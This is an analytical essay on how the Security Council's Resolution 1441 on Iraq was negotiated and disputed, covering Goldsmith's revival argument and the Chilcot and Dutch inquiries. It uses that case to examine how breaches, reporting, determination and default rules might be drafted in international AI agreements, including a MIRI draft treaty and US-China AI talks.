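# Resolution 1441 and the design of escalation clauses in international AI agreements

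## What Resolution 1441 was and what an escalation clause does

The United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002 in response to Iraq's suspected chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Council found Iraq in breach of disarmament terms dating from 1991, gave it one last chance to comply, sent inspectors back to Iraq and arranged for any new breach to come before the Council again. All fifteen members voted in favour. Less than five months later, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, and governments that had voted for the resolution disagreed over whether it permitted the invasion.

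The dispute was over an escalation clause, a provision in a treaty or resolution that links a breach to a stronger response, such as inspection, sanctions, shutdown or force. An international agreement on advanced AI will need one if cheating is to have consequences. Resolution 1441 is a useful case because the Council's members negotiated its wording for weeks, publicly explained how they understood it, and had to apply it within months.

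### When the UN Charter allows force

The UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, forbids states to threaten or use force against one another (Article 2(4)), with two exceptions. A state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs (Article 51), and the Security Council may order or authorise coercion under Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace.

Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may then impose measures short of force, such as trade sanctions (Article 41), or turn to military action if it judges that those would be inadequate (Article 42). Its decisions bind every UN member. The Council has no army because states never concluded the special agreements through which the Charter's drafters expected them to provide troops. It instead authorises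 willing governments to fight, and since 1990 its usual wording for this has been "all necessary means". Diplomats on every side understand the phrase to include war, although it does not mention war, so whether a resolution contains it matters a great deal.

Five of the fifteen Council members hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A decision on substance needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five can veto it by voting against. This makes it hard to authorise force and just as hard to withdraw an authorisation, since a single permanent member can block the repeal. The veto therefore favours whatever state of affairs an earlier resolution has put in place, and much of the argument about Iraq was over what that state of affairs was.

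### The chain from 678 to 1441

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day in Resolution 660. Resolution 678, adopted on 29 November 1990, gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave. After that, states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to uphold Resolution 660 and the resolutions that followed it, and "to restore international peace and security in the area". An American-led coalition drove Iraq out early in 1991.

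Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear-weapons material. It also had to admit inspectors from a new UN Special Commission and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The Council did not specify whether Iraq's acceptance of these terms would end the 1990 authorisation permanently or only suspend it, so that a later breach could revive it.

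Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years and in 1998 ended all cooperation. The Council replaced the Special Commission in 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but no inspector worked in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002. On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take further action unless Iraq disarmed at once. Four days later Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. About seven weeks of bargaining followed, during which the United States and the United Kingdom dropped an early draft that would have authorised "all necessary means" if Iraq committed a further breach.

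Six numbered paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) carry the escalation clause:

- In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, including those in Resolution 687. A material breach, in treaty law, is a violation serious enough to entitle the other parties to suspend or end their own obligations.
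- In paragraph 2 it nonetheless gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and set up a stricter inspection regime.
- Paragraph 4 covers what Iraq might do next. False statements or omissions in its weapons declaration, and failure to comply and cooperate fully, would amount to a further material breach, which would go to the Council "for assessment".
- Paragraph 11 directs the heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA to report immediately any Iraqi interference with inspections and any failure to disarm.
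- In paragraph 12 the Council undertook to meet as soon as it received a report, "in order to consider the situation and the need for full compliance".
- In paragraph 13 it recalled, "in that context", that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if the violations continued.

In the preamble, the Council recalled its authorisation of force in Resolution 678 and its 1991 declaration that the ceasefire would be based on Iraq's acceptance of Resolution 687. Neither passage contains an order, but lawyers could use both in their arguments.

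On 13 November Iraq wrote to the UN Secretary-General, objecting to the resolution but confirming that inspectors could enter. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reached Baghdad on 18 November with an advance team of thirty, and inspections began on 27 November. On 7 December Iraq handed over a declaration of more than 12,000 pages. By the time the inspectors withdrew on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to a note in Oxford's database of international law, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)* (2018). The inspectors had found no stockpiles of working chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq had opened sites promptly, including a presidential site.

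The Council met again on 19 March, hours before the attack, and Russia said that no Council decision on Iraq authorised force outside the Charter. The invasion began on 20 March. Without a new resolution, Washington and London argued that Iraq's breach had revived the 1990 authorisation of force.

### The five parts of a clause

Suppose a treaty forbids any AI training run above a fixed amount of computation, and inspectors find a data centre its government never declared. What happens next depends on five questions that the drafters either settled or left open.

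The breach is the conduct that triggers the clause. It might be only the oversized training run, or it might also include hiding the building or turning inspectors away. The report is the allegation that brings the matter to the treaty's governing body, and someone must have the right or the duty to make it. A determination is an authoritative finding that the breach occurred. Inspectors can report an undeclared data centre in good faith and be wrong about what it does, so a clause that treats a report as a determination lets the inspectors, or a hostile government, start the response. The response is whatever the finding permits or requires, from extra monitoring to shutdown, and someone must carry it out.

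The default rule determines what happens if the governing body meets and adopts nothing. It can let the accused state carry on as before, in which case deadlock protects that state, or it can start sanctions unless members vote to stop them. If the text has no default rule, the parties fall back on general international law and older instruments, and may well disagree about what those allow.

Resolution 1441 fits this scheme unevenly.

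| Part | What the Council wrote | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | False statements or omissions, and failure to comply and cooperate fully (paragraph 4) | How serious a lapse had to be |
| Report | Blix and ElBaradei must report at once (paragraph 11) | Whether a member state's report would count equally; paragraph 4 names no reporter |
| Determination | Iraq already stands in material breach (paragraph 1); further breaches go to the Council "for assessment" (paragraph 4) | Whether "assessment" means a formal finding by the Council |
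| Response | "Serious consequences" (paragraph 13) | What these are, and who may impose them |
| Default rule | The Council meets immediately (paragraph 12) | What follows if it adopts nothing |

The Council was most specific about the inspections. Iraq had seven days to confirm that it would comply and thirty to file its declaration, and the inspectors had forty-five days to resume work. They could fly their own aircraft over Iraq, freeze all movement around a site and interview officials with no Iraqi observer in the room. The Council required itself to meet immediately after a report of non-compliance, but set no date by which it had to decide anything. Only one sentence of the resolution covers the consequences of non-compliance, and it recalls the Council's past warnings.

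Paragraph 12 is a return-to-the-council clause, meaning one that sends a reported breach back to the governing body before anything further happens. This is different from requiring a second decision, which would be a new vote authorising the response. Members did not keep the two separate in their speeches after the vote, which are printed in the record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002). The American and British ambassadors both said that the text contained no "automaticity", the property of a clause under which a response becomes lawful without a further collective decision, but they promised that a new breach would return to the Council for discussion. Mexico's ambassador said that the resolution had ruled out automatic force "without the explicit agreement of the Council". The words of paragraph 12 fit both statements, since "consider" obliges the Council to hold a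 discussion, which can end without agreement, and does not oblige anyone to wait for a vote.

Minutes after the vote, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, openly added a default rule of his own. If the Council failed to act decisively, he said, the resolution did not constrain any member state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. The resolution contains no such sentence, and none that contradicts it.

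### AI agreements in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less about AI than the Council had agreed about Iraq. The main channel is between the United States and China. The two countries held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The visit produced eight outcomes, listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh establishes a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November. The White House announced the same two steps, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

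*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Of the five parts, the channel provides only a means of reporting. The published outcomes don't limit what either country may build, so there is no breach to report and no response to argue over. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

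The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent expected the two to meet again at the G20 summit in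 Miami in mid-December.

In 2002 the Security Council's members disagreed about what Resolution 1441 meant, but they were all working from the same text. After Shenzhen, the public had only one official's description of an understanding that the other government's account left out, which makes it hard to hold either government to it.

The United Nations has discussed AI more than it has built institutions to deal with it. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Four members of the Security Council issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the statement takes no direct position on AI governance, and she attributed its careful wording to divisions over whether the Council should have any role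 in the subject. The Council held another informal session on AI on 2 September 2026. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, explains that the Council still has no systematic way of drawing on technical expertise. The Council has also done little to work out when a danger from AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39, a finding it needs before it can use its Chapter VII powers. The Center also judges that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated AI body. A drafter who plans to refer breaches of an AI agreement to the Security Council should therefore not assume that the Council is ready to handle them.

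Worked-out escalation clauses on AI are found only in proposals. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed one in November 2025. MIRI is an American research organisation which holds that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving today's safe applications available. The team offers the proposal as direction for research and policy, and concedes that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

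The MIRI draft agreement has fifteen articles and works mainly by controlling computing power, because chips are easier to count than software. MIRI's *Summary* gives the thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring and approval, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. About thirty models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the ban would start at a tenth of that level. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025.

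A technical body would run inspections and update the definitions. An Executive Council would sit above it, starting with two members, the United States and China, and deciding by unanimous consensus. A government would have five days to answer an inquiry about its conduct. If the Executive Council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which could include sabotage and military force.

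MIRI does not expect states to adopt such a treaty immediately, so it outlines three stages. States would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and only after that agree to verifiable limits. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

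The draft also changes who judges violations. Iraq had no seat on the Security Council in 2002, so it could not vote on its own case. On MIRI's Executive Council, the two states with the most advanced AI would be the only judges, and a rule of unanimous consensus, read literally, would let either of them block a finding against itself.

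## How the same text was read as permitting and forbidding war

On 17 March 2003, three days before the invasion of Iraq, the British government published its legal case for taking part. Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General and the government's chief legal adviser, gave it in a short written answer in the House of Lords. Goldsmith (2003), in *HL Deb 17 March 2003 vol 646 cc2-3WA*, argued that Security Council Resolutions 678 (1990), 687 (1991) and 1441, read together, made force lawful. This is the revival argument, the claim that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms brought the 1990 authorisation of force back into effect.

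### The revival argument

Goldsmith reached his conclusion in nine steps:

1. In Resolution 678 the Council authorised force to eject Iraq from Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In Resolution 687 it obliged Iraq to eliminate its weapons of mass destruction. That resolution suspended the authority to use force but did not end it.
3. A material breach of Resolution 687 revives the authority.
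4. In Resolution 1441 the Council determined that Iraq had been, and remained, in material breach.
5. It gave Iraq a final opportunity and warned it of serious consequences.
6. It decided that a failure at any time to comply and cooperate fully would be a further material breach.
7. Iraq had plainly failed to comply.
8. The authority to use force had therefore revived.
9. If the Council had meant to require a further decision, it would have written that into Resolution 1441. The text calls only for reports and a discussion.

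Steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 stay close to the Council's words. The others are inferences, and the case depends on them: that the 1990 authority outlived the ceasefire, that a breach could restore it, that Iraq had committed one, and that the Council's silence about a second decision meant none was needed.

The idea of revival predates Goldsmith. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* traces it to August 1992, when Carl-August Fleischhauer, the UN's Legal Counsel, advised the Secretary-General that the ceasefire had suspended the authority to use force and that a serious enough violation could permit force again. In January 1993 the Council's president issued two statements warning Iraq of serious consequences. Within days the United States, Britain and France attacked Iraq from the air, and the Secretary-General said publicly that the raid had a mandate under Resolution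 678. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, Britain again relied on revival.

Fleischhauer had added the condition, however, that the Council itself must agree that Iraq had violated its obligations and that the violation was serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. The Council could do this in a presidential statement, without a new resolution, but individual governments could never make the judgement for it. The British government's law officers gave Tony Blair much the same advice in 1997.

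Goldsmith omits this condition from his third step. His fourth seems to meet it, since the Council did find Iraq in material breach in November 2002. But in the next paragraph of the resolution, the Council gave Iraq a last chance, and Goldsmith accepted in his confidential advice that this offer suspended the legal effect of the finding. The case for war therefore required someone to determine that Iraq had failed to take that chance. In his published answer, Goldsmith said only that Iraq's failure was "plain".

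### The American version

The American government's lawyers thought that no such finding by the Council was necessary. They held that whether Iraq was in breach was a matter of objective fact, which any member state could assess. Goldsmith recorded their view in *The Attorney-General’s advice of 7 March* (2003), the confidential paper he wrote for Blair after meeting them in Washington. He knew of no other state that agreed. One of the lawyers was William Taft, the State Department's Legal Adviser, who published an article on the war's legality with Todd Buchwald later that year. In *Remaining Valid*, Fry treats the article as an official position because Taft and Buchwald attached no disclaimer.

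According to the Iraq Inquiry, Taft and his colleagues told Goldsmith that Resolution 1441 already contained two determinations of breach. One was the finding in paragraph 1, and the other was paragraph 4, where the Council had used the words "cooperate fully" so that any lapse would count. They accepted that an hour's delay at a site gate might be trivial but thought Iraq was well past that point. They described the inspectors as "reporters not assessors". Council members had to take part in good faith in the discussion that paragraph 12 required, but the Americans believed they had already done so, for example when Secretary of State Colin Powell presented evidence to the Council on 5 February.

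The United States wanted a resolution that did not limit the right to use force it believed it already had, while Britain, according to its own lawyers, had no such right unless the Council granted one. Goldsmith considered whether the resolution could therefore mean different things for the two countries, and concluded that if paragraph 12 required a further Council decision, the requirement applied to both.

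The American version avoids the gap in Goldsmith's argument but creates a larger problem. If each government may judge the breach for itself, any coalition member that loses patience can declare the "final opportunity" over and end a ceasefire whose terms the Council set.

Fry (2007) found both versions doubtful and proposed another argument for the same conclusion. In Resolution 686, a provisional measure of March 1991, the Council stated that the authority to use force would remain valid until Iraq had met a list of demands. Fry argues that Iraq never met them all, so the authority continued until 2003 and needed no revival. Henderson (2010), in *An Assessment of the UK's Legal Justification for the Use of Force*, points out that those demands essentially concerned the occupation of Kuwait, not disarmament, and that the authority remained valid only for enforcing them. Fry's argument would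 at best support using force to secure the demands still unmet. It is hard to extend it to an invasion that the invading governments justified by Iraq's weapons.

### The case that the Council had authorised nothing

Opponents of the war disputed how its supporters read all three resolutions. Resolution 678 authorised force to uphold the Council's demand for withdrawal from Kuwait "and all subsequent relevant resolutions", which supporters took to include the later disarmament terms. Henderson noted that the preamble used nearly the same phrase for the resolutions the Council had already passed between August and November 1990. He thought it absurd that the Council would have authorised force to carry out resolutions it had not yet conceived of, and found that no member had mentioned disarmament at the vote.

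The authorisation also covered restoring "international peace and security in the area", which is harder to limit to freeing Kuwait. Christopher Greenwood, a British professor who led the team that helped Goldsmith prepare his public case, argued that the phrase would be redundant if it meant only that. Orakhelashvili, in *Submission to the Inquiry on the UK’s Legal Justification*, replied that the invasion was the only breach of the peace the Council had identified, so reversing it restored the peace. Henderson doubted that the war was legal but conceded that the words could have the wider meaning.

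Both sides could cite Resolution 687. Opponents could point out that several members, including the United States, described the ceasefire as permanent at the vote. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers 2004) adds two more arguments for their side. The Council ended the resolution by deciding "to take such further steps as may be required", which suggests that it reserved those steps for itself. And if the ceasefire was an agreement, it was between Iraq and the Council, so a breach could not restore rights to coalition governments that were not parties to it. But the resolution also affirmed the Council's earlier resolutions, including 678, except where it expressly changed them, and Henderson concludes that it did not expressly suspend or end the authority to use force under 678.

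Orakhelashvili argues that even if supporters of revival are right that the authorisation to use force was suspended, resuming it should take a collective decision, because the Council had both granted and suspended it collectively. Fleischhauer's 1992 opinion, the best authority for revival, also supports this conclusion.

In their arguments about Resolution 1441 itself, opponents relied mostly on what it lacks. It does not contain the phrase "all necessary means". The Council found a material breach but attached no legal consequence to it, and, as Byers observes, material breach is not an established part of UN law. The Council also decided to "remain seized of the matter", diplomatic language for keeping an issue on its agenda.

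Those who read the resolution as permitting war pointed to its warning of "serious consequences". Goldsmith said Council practice had made the phrase an accepted way of indicating force. Brollowski, in *Submission to the Chilcot Inquiry*, denied that anyone had ever understood it as an authorisation. The raids of January 1993 are the best evidence for Goldsmith, because they followed a direct warning of "serious consequences". But the Council's president had just condemned particular Iraqi acts on its behalf. In March 2003 the Council had issued no such statement, and the inspectors had not reported a material breach.

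### The meeting and the missing sentence

Paragraph 12 required the Council to meet "in order to consider the situation". If a discussion was enough, it is hard to see what the meeting was for. Goldsmith himself warned, in a January draft and again on 7 March, that this reading would reduce the Council's role to a formality, since war could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of members spoke against it.

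Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, had negotiated much of the text and wrote to Goldsmith to change his mind. Straw argued that the meeting gave France, Russia and China time, further reports and a chance to influence events. That is a real purpose, but it does not explain why paragraph 4 ends by providing that breaches would be reported to the Council "for assessment". In January, Goldsmith thought those words "must mean something". Britain accepted that trivial lapses did not count, so someone had to judge whether a lapse was serious, and Goldsmith read the paragraph as giving that job to the Council. Straw answered that the negotiators had deliberately left open who would decide.

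Brollowski tried to settle the matter by examining how the Council had used "consider" before. In 1993 it undertook to consider further measures against Haiti's military rulers, and it later authorised force in a separate resolution. It did much the same on Somalia. These cases support the opponents, because each time the Council took the next step itself. But in one of the Haiti resolutions the Council promised to "consider and decide", which suggests that its drafters add the second verb when they want it to do both. Brollowski attributes the addition to the Council's wish to act quickly.

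Orakhelashvili reads the word "consider" more narrowly, and his reading is more convincing. The Council promised only to deliberate, because nobody can guarantee that its members will agree. But "consider" does not mean that individual members may decide for themselves if the Council fails to reach a decision.

Supporters reasonably asked why, if war needed a second decision, the text does not say so. France and Russia had proposed such wording and had not obtained it. Brollowski replied that the United States and Britain had likewise failed to obtain the words "all necessary means". Orakhelashvili added that the International Court of Justice, in its *Namibia* opinion of 1971, held that a body does not endorse the opposite of a proposal merely by failing to adopt it. Under that rule, neither failed proposal shows that the Security Council endorsed the opposite position.

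The meaning of Resolution 1441's silence depends on the law that would have applied without it. If the 1990 authority to use force was only suspended, the Council needed explicit wording to stop a breach from reviving it. If that authority had ended in 1991, the Charter's ban on force applied, and the Council needed explicit wording to lift the ban. Each side took its default rule from its own reading of the older resolutions, so Goldsmith's ninth step persuades only readers who already accept his second and third.

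### Goldsmith's change of view

Goldsmith held both positions within two months. On 11 November 2002, three days after the vote, he told Blair's chief of staff that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legality of a war without a second resolution. The next day Straw told him that the Council was basically telling Iraq to comply or else. Goldsmith replied that the question was who would decide the "or else".

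The Foreign Office formally asked for his opinion on 9 December, in a letter from its chief legal adviser, Michael Wood, but said it did not want an answer yet. Wood described two possible readings. On the first, force required a further Council decision. On the second, the Council had already authorised force, provided that Iraq failed to take its final opportunity and the Council held a discussion.

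In the draft advice he gave Blair on 14 January, Goldsmith concluded that using force would require a second Security Council decision. He wrote that this decision did not have to be a resolution and that a presidential statement could be enough. He also rejected the idea that Britain could disregard an "unreasonable" veto, because the Charter does not require a permanent member to have good reasons for its veto. Blair kept saying in public that he would not rule out action after such a veto, and the Iraq Inquiry found that this was at odds with the draft.

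Wood was blunter, warning Straw on 24 January that using force without the Council's authority would "amount to the crime of aggression". Straw replied that he noted the advice but did not accept it, arguing that international law was an uncertain field with no court to resolve such questions as a domestic court would. Wood later told the Inquiry that the lack of a court was a reason for more care, since no judge would correct a mistake and every government's conduct sets a precedent. His deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, testified that all the Foreign Office lawyers dealing with the matter shared his view that force needed a second resolution. She resigned over the decision to go to war. Bindman reports in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that her resignation letter, once public, increased the pressure on the government to publish Goldsmith's advice in full.

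By then Goldsmith had changed his position. He discussed the negotiations with Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, on 23 January, received Straw's letter on 6 February and met the American lawyers on 10 February. Two days later, in a draft, his office accepted for the first time that "a reasonable case" existed for war without a second resolution.

In his advice of 7 March, Goldsmith set out both readings at length. The government released the advice on 28 April 2005, and JURIST's *Iraq war legal advice* (2005) excerpted it. Goldsmith called the text ambiguous and thought a further resolution was the safest course. He accepted that there was a reasonable case for war without one, but added that a court "might well conclude" that paragraphs 4 and 12 required another decision. He acknowledged that the claim that France had knowingly voted for only a discussion rested on American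 assurances and "a couple of telegrams". He also said the case would hold only if Britain had hard evidence of Iraqi non-compliance, and that the inspectors' views on this would be highly significant.

Goldsmith's earlier advice, that there was a reasonable case that the war would be lawful, did not satisfy the people who would have to carry out the policy. Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, and Juliet Wheldon, the government's senior solicitor, who spoke for the civil service, wanted a yes or no answer. On 13 March Goldsmith told his staff that, on balance, "the better view" was that the war would be lawful. The Inquiry later asked how he could give a more certain answer without more legal argument. He said that he had answered a different question, having first considered whether a reasonable case existed and then which side he thought was right. The change in his answer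 is therefore weak evidence that the text had become clearer.

Someone still had to determine that Iraq had failed to take its last chance. On 14 March Goldsmith's office wrote to Downing Street that this was "a judgment for the Prime Minister". The next day Blair's private secretary replied that Blair's unequivocal view was that Iraq was in further material breach. Neither letter mentions the inspectors' views, although Goldsmith had advised only a week earlier that they would matter greatly. Britain had long maintained that only the Council could judge such a breach. It now held that the Council had done so in advance, through paragraph 4, and that only the facts remained to be established. The Prime Minister decided those himself, which in practice brought Britain close to the American position.

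The Cabinet received the nine-step answer on 17 March but not the longer advice. Two barristers, Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy, promptly published a rebuttal, which appears in MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq*. They said the argument was wrong and that a war without clear authorisation would be contrary to international law. That November, Goldsmith (2003) described his published answer as a summary consistent with his detailed advice, in *HL Deb 06 November 2003 vol 654 c129WA*. The answer reached a conclusion that the advice had treated as arguable, and it left out all the reasons for doubt.

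### What two official inquiries concluded

The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016 under Sir John Chilcot, examined how the government had concluded that the war was lawful. It did not decide whether that conclusion was right, which Chilcot said only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could do. Most of its criticism concerned the determination that Iraq was in breach. The Inquiry could not establish what specific grounds Blair had relied on. He had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence, and the Inquiry thought that senior ministers should have examined the question together. It also found that ministers should have seen written advice setting out the conflicting arguments, but it rejected the charge that anyone had misled the Cabinet on 17 March.

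The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002* found that the negotiators' compromise over Resolution 1441 had created "deliberate ambiguities" in the text about how serious a breach had to be, who would determine it and whether a second resolution would follow. Byers had argued much the same in 2004.

A Dutch inquiry did rule on the law. In January 2010 a committee under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, concluded that the war, which the Netherlands had supported politically, had no adequate mandate in international law. The committee acknowledged that Resolution 1441 was ambiguous in places, but held that nobody could reasonably read it as allowing individual states to use force without the Council's authorisation. Byers, by contrast, thinks both sides' arguments are at least plausible. Neither inquiry could bind other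 governments, but the Dutch finding shows that an ambiguous text can still rule out some readings.

### The rules for reading a resolution

States agreed on rules for interpreting treaties in Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, a reader interprets the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader also considers later agreements between the parties and later practice that shows what they agreed. Under Article 32, a reader may use the drafting history to confirm the result, or to find the meaning when the text is obscure or leads to an absurd outcome.

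The Vienna rules for interpreting treaties have no equivalent for Security Council resolutions. In the *Namibia* opinion, which Brollowski quotes, the International Court said to judge a resolution's effect by its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and, in general, all circumstances that might help. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the Court accepted the Vienna rules as guidance but said other factors must also be considered, because a single collective body issues resolutions and drafts them very differently from treaties.

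Michael Wood had taken a similar line in a 1998 article, several years before he advised on Iraq. He thought readers should consider a resolution's purpose and the political circumstances in which the Council adopted it, and he called it "highly artificial" to apply every treaty rule to resolutions. Orakhelashvili objects that treaties also result from political bargaining, and that a lawyer's own list of factors lacks the authority of a code. He reads resolutions as agreements among the states that voted for them. Brollowski thinks they are closer to executive acts, because they bind every UN member, including states that never agreed to them.

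The method of interpretation affected the answer, but not always in the same direction. Goldsmith observed that a narrow reading of the words supported war without a further assessment, because the Council had already decided in paragraph 4 that any failure would be a breach. He also observed that the members' public statements suggested otherwise. Fry would keep to the words of a resolution unless they are ambiguous. Orakhelashvili also starts from the words but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he considers the Charter and its ban on force part of their context.

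Evidence outside the text does not settle the matter either. Henderson treats what the members said collectively when they adopted the resolution as decisive, and notes that a permanent member's veto gives it no special authority over what a text means. He thinks the consensus was that the Council would decide. Goldsmith found the statements less conclusive. Mexico and Ireland had clearly asked for a further decision, but he thought members who welcomed the absence of automaticity might only have feared an attack straight after the vote.

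In the private negotiations, France and Russia had failed to obtain a requirement for a second decision. This history supported the reading that permitted war, and Goldsmith relied on it heavily in March. In January he had written that the words of a resolution mattered more than the negotiation before it. Wood had also warned him that a court would probably not accept Britain's telegrams, which were not agreed records and described private meetings.

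Jochen Frowein, a German international lawyer, favoured presuming in such cases that the Council has not authorised force unless it has done so clearly. The argument is that the Charter makes force the exception, so doubt should count against the state that wants to use it. Goldsmith did not accept that authorisation had to be explicit, and the strikes of 1993 gave him a precedent. Still, an authorisation is hard to repeal because any permanent member can veto the repeal, and this is a strong practical reason to prefer Frowein's approach.

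### How the rules would differ for a treaty

Resolution 1441 bound Iraq without its consent, whereas an AI treaty and its escalation clause would bind only the states that accepted them, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. A country accused of cheating on the treaty would therefore have consented to the clause, and several of the disputes over Iraq would take a different form.

The Vienna rules would apply directly to an AI treaty, so nobody could argue over whether they fit. Under those rules, a declaration made when a treaty is concluded forms part of its context only if all the parties agreed to it or the others accepted it as related to the treaty. Suppose a government announced at the signing that it would enforce the limits alone if the governing body failed to act, much as the American ambassador did in November 2002. Its statement would change little unless the other parties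 accepted it, including the state it had in mind. Similarly, later practice carries weight under Article 31 only if it establishes what the parties agree the treaty means, whereas the raids of 1993 helped to build a case against Iraq without Iraq's agreement. The parties could also keep an agreed record of the negotiations, so that their lawyers would not have to rely on one delegation's telegrams.

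"Material breach" would also have a defined effect. Article 60 defines it as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose, and such a breach can allow other parties to suspend their obligations. That remedy is awkward for an agreement that limits AI training, because if one state carried out a forbidden training run, its rivals might then be lawfully free to start their own. Drafters who want inspections, the surrender of chips or a shutdown instead have to write those responses into the text.

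A presumption like Frowein's would matter less for non-military responses, because states are free to consent to them in advance. It would still apply fully to military action, where the UN Charter prevails over any other treaty.

Finally, the parties to an AI treaty could give a named court or tribunal jurisdiction over questions about how to read its escalation clause when they sign. Goldsmith had to estimate how a court might interpret paragraphs 4 and 12 without knowing whether one would ever hear the case. He thought the question was most likely to reach a court through a General Assembly request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice.

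## Defining a breach and choosing who reports and confirms it

In paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, the Security Council provided that "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's weapons declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully would constitute a further material breach. The word "and" did not make clear whether Iraq had to do both. An omission in a long document is easy to find and may be innocent, whereas a pattern of obstruction takes time to appear. If an omission alone was enough, a government that wanted war could claim a breach as soon as it had read the declaration.

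### The "and" in paragraph 4

The United States and Britain introduced the provision in their draft of 23 October 2002, and the Iraq Inquiry describes how uneasy it made the other permanent members. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, objected that thirty days was too short for Iraq to declare its civilian chemical and biological programmes, when an omission could count as a breach. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador, told the Council on 25 October that an omission would not by itself be a cause for war. In the last days of the negotiation, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the other permanent members' ambassadors that an omission on its own would not even be a material breach.

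By then Greenstock doubted that paragraph 4 was worth keeping. On 1 November he warned the Americans that Russia, France and China might all veto the resolution because of it. He suggested deleting it and moving the words about false statements into paragraph 11, which lists what the inspectors must report. Inspectors would then have reported an omission to the Council without the resolution classifying it in advance as a breach, but paragraph 4 stayed in the final text.

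A month later American government lawyers contradicted Negroponte. On 7 December, the day Iraq handed over its declaration, John Yoo of the Justice Department signed *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion for the Vice President's counsel. The Office had not yet seen the declaration. It read "and" in paragraph 4 as "or", and so concluded that false statements or omissions would by themselves be a further material breach.

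The opinion cites American judges who had read "and" that way in statutes, wills and contracts, but it relies mainly on an argument from absurdity. If a further breach required both a false or incomplete declaration and a failure to cooperate, Iraq could file an honest declaration, then shut out the inspectors or even attack them, and still not be in further breach. This is a good reason to think that a failure to cooperate had to be enough alone, but a weaker reason to think the same of an omission. The Council could sensibly have treated obstruction as a breach in itself and an omission as a breach only as part of wider obstruction, which is close to what Negroponte had told his colleagues.

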